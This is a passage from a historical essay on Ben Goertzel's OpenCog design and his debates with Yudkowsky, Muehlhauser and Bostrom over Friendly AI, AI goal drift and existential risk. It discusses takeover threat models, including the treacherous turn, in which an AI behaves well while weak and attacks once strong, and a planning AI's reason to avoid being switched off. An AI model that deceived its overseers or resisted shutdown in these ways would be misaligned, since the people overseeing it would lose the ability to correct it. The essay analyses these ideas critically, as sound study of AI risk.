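A more fundamental criticism had come from inside the Singularity Institute in August 2008, when Yudkowsky's *Dreams of AI Design* attacked AI designs that consist of boxes with meaningful labels and arrows between them. The post names neither Goertzel nor OpenCog. Yudkowsky argued that such a diagram seems to explain intelligence only because the reader's brain fills in what a label like "creativity" means. A real explanation, he argued, breaks a mental ability down into steps that are not mental. He gave the example of chess, where telling a computer to make "good moves" is no use until somebody has thought of searching the tree of possible moves and replies.

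Large parts of OpenCog pass this test. The PLN formula is arithmetic and MOSES is a definite search procedure, so neither needs a sympathetic reader to imagine how it works. The objection applies more to cognitive synergy, because the expectation that the parts will together amount to a mind is much closer to an arrow between boxes in a diagram than to a specified mechanism.

Yudkowsky also mocked systems whose "knowledge" consists of tokens with labels such as "apple". That criticism applies to an Atomspace that programmers have filled by hand, but Goertzel planned for the dog to connect "ball" with things it had seen and picked up. Joel, an OpenCog developer, later told a reader of Goertzel's blog that some nodes would match recognisable symbols, while others would arise as the system developed and might be hard for people to interpret.

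Goertzel joined the discussion under Yudkowsky's post after his name came up. He thought OpenCog could reach human-level AGI in perhaps three to ten years with adequate funding, but said he had no mathematical proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the estimate. He would consider the work about equally worthwhile if the estimate was wrong by a factor of five, but would think seriously about switching to brain scanning, quantum computing or a completely different design if it was wrong by a factor of ten. He defended his position by saying he had discussed the issues with many knowledgeable people, so if he was making a mistake, it was not a naive one.

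Yudkowsky thought that most people who hoped to build AGI made the mistake of asking which known techniques to apply and overlooking the scientific problems that nobody yet understood. Goertzel's $10 million a year was for testing a design he already had. When a reader asked Yudkowsky what he would do with government money, he wanted up to about the same amount each year, but said that, with luck, his researchers would be ready to start coding in less than a decade.

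Yudkowsky identified what was missing from the case for OpenCog, but he did not show that the design would fail. That would have required examining its parts closely, which the discussion did very little. A commenter in *SEQ RERUN Dreams of AI Design*, a later discussion of the same post, raised a more practical difficulty for Goertzel's virtual babies: it is hard to check whether a computer that is supposed to learn like an infant is working as intended.

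### What became of OpenCog

In October 2010 Goertzel had just finished a 900-page book on the design with his co-authors. Its last chapter described how the system would respond to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks". In a blog post that month, *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010), he wrote that the team had implemented "maybe 40%" of the design. He had given the same figure for Novamente's software in early 2007. The two designs were similar but not identical, and he said the number depended on how one measured it, but the matching figures do not suggest rapid progress over those three and a half years.

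Goertzel warned that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of its abilities, especially as the team had mostly built the parts that Novamente's paying customers needed. If he was right, the disappointing results so far were little evidence against the design, but they didn't support it either, and he had a hard time persuading donors. He argued that the whole system should reach human level if all the parts worked roughly as expected, and that they very probably would. This argument assumed cognitive synergy, which a sceptical donor most needed to see demonstrated.

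In the post, Goertzel said he wanted 33 people for five years, at about $5 million a year including equipment and offices. For $25 million he expected an "AGI toddler", a virtual or robotic child that the team could study and teach. It might take three years or as many as eight. Moving the work to a cheaper country could reduce the cost to $10 million. He had talked to a number of people who could afford this, but an AI expert at their local university was likely to tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that OpenCog needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to make people take AGI seriously, as the first satellite had done for space flight. But such a demonstration seemed to need serious money too. One possibility, he wrote, was to make enough progress on a virtual toddler with his existing limited funding for it to serve as the Sputnik.

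OpenCog continued with a smaller team. Goertzel had nearly secured two years' pay for a handful of full-time staff. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using the software to control robots, and developers in Hong Kong applied it to video game characters, but none of this work became the Sputnik Goertzel had hoped for.

Goertzel and his colleagues later began rebuilding the system as OpenCog Hyperon, which keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the same graph as the rest of the system's knowledge, so one program can inspect and change another. SingularityNET, the AI company Goertzel leads, released an early version of Hyperon in 2024.

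The theory was still unfinished at the end of that year. In a 2024 paper, Goertzel wrote that researchers were still formalising the meaning of PLN's logic for Hyperon. He compared PLN with NARS, a rival reasoning system by Pei Wang which had originally inspired PLN, and found that the two often give similar results when background probabilities are very uncertain. He based this on an analysis of the formulas and some simple calculations, and did not measure how well either system performed a task.

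In the same paper, he wrote that large language models fail at logical reasoning "in glaring and well-documented ways". Two years later such models were proving long-open conjectures, and Hyperon had produced nothing comparable.

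## The disagreement with Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute over Friendly AI

At the 2007 Summit, where Goertzel gave his nine-year forecast, Yudkowsky gave a talk called "The Challenge of Friendly AI". Yudkowsky wanted somebody to solve Friendly design before anyone built an advanced AGI. Goertzel thought nobody could guarantee a good outcome, but he expected clear goals, good teaching and experiments with simple AGIs to make a bad one unlikely.

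By 2009 he was calling part of this approach "ethical synergy". It extends cognitive synergy, the idea that each of OpenCog's learning methods can help when another gets stuck, to moral learning. Besides learning rules, children learn kindness by forming habits, remembering occasions when somebody got hurt, and sensing what other people feel. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that people grasp human values largely in these implicit ways, so the best way to pass them on to an AGI was probably to live and work with it. He admitted that this offered no guarantees.

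His demonstrations did not test this idea. The virtual dog learned tricks from praise and criticism, which it could do without caring about its owner.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky appeared on a panel together at the August 2010 Summit, with the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and the AI researcher Shane Legg. A LessWrong post, *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), lists the panel's title as "Narrow and General Intelligence". Goertzel made his detailed case against the Institute's view in an essay two months later.

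### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the essay in response to hostile comments. When he blogged about his plans for OpenCog, some readers who shared the Institute's views told him they hoped he would fail, because they believed an AGI without a proof of Friendliness would kill everyone. One compared going ahead to committing the Holocaust.

Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, as he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could. He rejected the claim that it very probably would, which he called the Scary Idea. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for that claim, so he put one together himself from four premises:

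- A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
- Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

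Goertzel thought the Singularity Institute's argument made sense if one accepted its premises. Readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, debated those premises at length under the title of Goertzel's 2010 essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, but wondered whether an AI with enough real-world intelligence might feel a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage it from crushing other beings. One commenter replied that intelligence and empathy occur together in animals because evolution produced both, and that engineers do not build AI by natural selection. Another thought an AI would gain more from endless cooperation with humans than from destroying them. But cooperation is attractive only while humans are more useful as partners than as raw material,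 and several readers pointed out that a superintelligence could turn people's atoms into something more useful to it.

Goertzel answered the argument that human value is fragile by saying that values had changed many times and already took many forms, so they seemed fairly robust. A commenter objected that those changes took generations, while an AGI might transform the world in weeks. Another said Goertzel had misdescribed the problem, which was mainly that programmers would underestimate how complex human values were and so get them wrong in the first place. This is a good reply, because Victorian and modern people disagree about a great deal but both want friends and dislike pain. A programmer who left out one of these would cause a much bigger change than any Goertzel pointed to.

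Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely until some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. A commenter compared this with nuclear fission, where the research took years but the explosion was over almost at once, and where understanding the bomb better would not have protected anyone in Hiroshima.

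The comparison leaves out what Goertzel hoped to do with the time, which was to study early AGIs, develop a theory of their intelligence and ethics, and then let humanity decide whether to continue, pause or build safeguards. However, he wrote in the same essay that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, a warning might not lead to a pause, and his plan would depend on the safeguards.

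Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely the different outcomes of a hard takeoff were. He thought the probabilities depended on features of the AGI that experiments would reveal, and stressed that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

In reply, one commenter assigned a score of 0 to stopping in order to work on Friendliness, 1 to continuing without disaster, and −1,000,000 to extinction. With a 1% chance of extinction, continuing has an expected score of about −10,000. Even if this estimate of the danger has only a 1% chance of being right, and there is otherwise no danger, the expected score is about −99. Others compared this to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists, but a defender noted that events with a 1% chance happen quite often.

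The calculation shows that a low probability is no reason to ignore the danger, but not that stopping is safer, because it leaves out any risk from a world without AGI. Goertzel thought people might need AGI to protect them from other technologies. If stopping carried even a 0.02% chance of an extinction that AGI would have prevented, stopping would score −200 and be the worse choice.

### Proof and experiment

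Goertzel also doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible. A proof applies to a mathematical model, but a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists may have misunderstood. Nobody knew how to define "Friendliness" as a goal exact enough to prove anything about. And he strongly suspected that any AGI that could run on affordable hardware would be unpredictable to some degree.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread drew the opposite conclusion from these doubts, arguing that nobody should build AGI at all if a proof is probably impossible. Another commenter thought that too little rigour would lead to disaster, but that too much would let a less careful team finish first.

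Readers also disagreed about testing. Some feared that merely running a self-improving AI in a laboratory could start a hard takeoff, so they thought its designers had to establish its safety first. Others thought it absurd to rely on a program that nobody had ever run. As a compromise, one reader proposed that developers stop their AIs from improving themselves, use them to design a Friendly successor, and have humans check the proof.

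In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the notes of a discussion with the Institute's leaders, Yudkowsky said developers would have to work with safety in mind from the ground up. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly one, though he did not rule one out. Goertzel planned to learn about safety from early AGIs and could change the design as he learned, so he did not need such a drastic technique. His plan did require early mistakes to be survivable.

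### Nobody is building a random mind

From January to May 2012, Goertzel debated these questions with Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where the Institute's Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer, told students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a random mind was unlikely to be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, and then raise it carefully. By his account, Salamon then retreated to the much weaker claim that the risk was not zero.

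Muehlhauser sympathised. He acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise the arguments. Goertzel said he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

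Kaj Sotala, who worked for the Institute, attempted one that March in *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (Sotala, 2012), a draft he posted for comments. He assumed exactly the kind of AGI that Goertzel proposed, and argued that any instruction to such a system relies on everyday concepts that people cannot fully define. An AGI without the human tendencies that shape how people learn concepts would probably learn slightly different ones, which humans would find hard to inspect. It might then exploit the differences. Sotala suggested that an AGI with a mostly correct picture of the world but a different concept of "time" might end up destroying humanity.

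A reader objected that a superintelligence could surely work out what people meant by "make people happy" and would do it. Sotala replied that an AI does not consult its programming to find out what its makers intended, because the programming drives it. Hunger evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people who learn this still get hungry when eating helps with neither.

The reader then pointed out that Google Maps finds the right destination without any deep understanding. But Sotala's point still holds, since an AI might understand what people want without having the same goals. The point gives less support to his conclusion that disaster is very likely, which requires small differences between concepts to usually have enormous consequences. That is plausible if an AI pursues a single goal to extremes, but Goertzel doubted that a real mind would work that way.

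### Would a superintelligence keep a stupid goal?

Goertzel and Muehlhauser both defined intelligence, for practical purposes, as the ability to achieve goals of any kind. By that definition, a brilliant machine could have the sole goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel felt that this goal was stupid, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and that the definition was missing something because it provided no basis for calling a goal stupid.

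Muehlhauser did not know what Goertzel meant. The goal was stupid by human standards, he argued, but the machine would not use those standards. He doubted that it would ever change its goal, for reasons he took from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A machine whose goal is to produce Mickey Mouse images can foresee that giving up the goal would lead to fewer of them, so it has a reason to keep the goal.

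Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real intelligence would rely partly on processes that its explicit goals did not control. Its goals might therefore drift as it interacted with the world, and he expected it to drift away from stupid goals. He conceded that he had no rigorous argument for this.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel thought the thesis might be true but asked who cared about "in principle". He proposed an "interdependency thesis", which holds that in practice some goals are much more likely than others at a given level of intelligence. He doubted, for example, that a superintelligence would keep the goal of calculating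 digits of pi. A reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi. Such people show that an intelligent being can love a narrow subject, but they also have other goals, such as eating, sleeping and spending time with friends.

Even if Goertzel was right that an AI's goals would drift, that would not make AGI safe, because goals that can drift away from Mickey Mouse can also drift away from kindness to humans. He needed them to drift in a good direction, and his only support for that was an intuition about the Cosmos and a hope that a good upbringing would have lasting effects.

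They also disagreed about convergent goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, which would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals. Goertzel thought AIs would develop these only if something like natural selection had shaped them. Muehlhauser answered that the ability to plan was enough. He was probably right, because an AI that can plan at all can work out that it will achieve little if somebody switches it off. Goertzel had a stronger objection to Bostrom's phrase "wide range", which doesn't specify what share of the AIs that people might actually build would behave this way.

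In his closing remarks, Goertzel said that both sides were relying mostly on intuition. He believed that OpenCog could become a benevolent AGI, but could rationally defend only the claim that this was plausible. He thought the Institute could likewise defend only the claim that a superhuman AGI might kill everyone. He also observed that people need only a rough intuition to start a project, but need a very strong argument, or a lot of hysteria, to stop someone else's. This is a fair description of politics, but it gives no reason to think a project is safe. If the Institute was right, Goertzel's project endangered people who had never agreed to take part in it.

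### Goertzel's alternatives

Goertzel wanted developers to work openly and learn as they went. In the 2010 essay he worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. Open-source code makes that misuse easier. A commenter on the essay also warned that if several groups obtained the code of a self-improving AI, the group that spent the least time checking each new version before letting it replace the previous one would get ahead.

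Goertzel returned to the subject in 2012 with the OpenCog developer Joel Pitt, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. The word "bias" fits his position, since he hoped to improve the odds of a friendly outcome but did not think anyone could guarantee it. Goertzel and Pitt also report the more optimistic view of Mark Waser, another AGI researcher, who had argued that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation and so makes Friendly AI essentially inevitable.

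Another proposal was an "AI Nanny", an AI that would watch over humanity and prevent AGI or other technologies from going wrong. Goertzel thought it could be considerably more intelligent than people without being designed to rewrite itself radically. Muehlhauser and Salamon suspected that building one would still require solving the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable. Muehlhauser reasoned that an advanced AI would try to improve itself to achieve its goals better. He nevertheless thought the idea deserved several papers. A Nanny with the wrong goals would also be especially dangerous, because its job would require the power to overrule everyone else.

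Goertzel's third proposal, GOLEM, was a design for an AI that might keep its original goals even while modifying itself extensively. He considered it greater progress towards Friendly AI than anything the Institute had published. But it needed far too much computing power to be practical, and he was not sure anyone would ever be able to build it. He still relied on teaching for OpenCog.

### The dispute after 2012

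In the 2010 essay, Goertzel named Bostrom among the respected futurists who did not accept the Scary Idea, and a LessWrong reader asked for evidence of this. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then presented the dangers at length. In a review article with the same main title, Goertzel (2015) treated Bostrom as the Scary Idea's most careful advocate. He complained that Bostrom argued that doom was possible but hinted throughout that it was probable.

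The article also shows how much Goertzel agreed with his opponents. He tended to accept that a human-level AGI with friendly goals would probably end up pursuing different ones if it were free to modify itself. He partly accepted that its new goals would have little to do with human values, but not that this would probably lead to human extinction. He suggested that very advanced AGIs might go off to some realm that humans cannot detect and leave humanity alone.

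The disagreement is surprisingly narrow. Goertzel's plan relied on teaching an AGI good values, yet he thought it would probably abandon the goals it started with. He could reply that teaching would still influence how it developed, since the descendants of an AI taught by humans would not be random minds, but he had no evidence of how long that influence would last. His view that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do is as much a reason to doubt that it will leave people alone as to doubt confident forecasts of extinction.

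Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely and suggested studying it in AIs below human level. Such experiments could reveal what makes an AI deceptive, but they are less useful for showing that a particular AI isn't deceptive, because one that planned a treacherous turn would behave well in the experiment too.

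Goertzel also thought many of Bostrom's examples applied only to AIs that maximise a numerical reward. In one, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. He expected such errors to be less likely in a system that learned human values by interacting with people, though he accepted that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

If anything, Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

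The large language models of 2026 provide some evidence about the earlier premises. Developers train them on human writing, so they are far from random minds, and they handle everyday concepts much better than Sotala's draft would suggest. That weakens the argument that an AI will misunderstand human values. But an AI may still not act on what it understands, and developers' methods for ensuring that it does are still imperfect. Progress has been gradual enough for researchers to study weaker systems before building stronger ones, as Goertzel expected. The companies involved have gone ahead without a proof of Friendliness.
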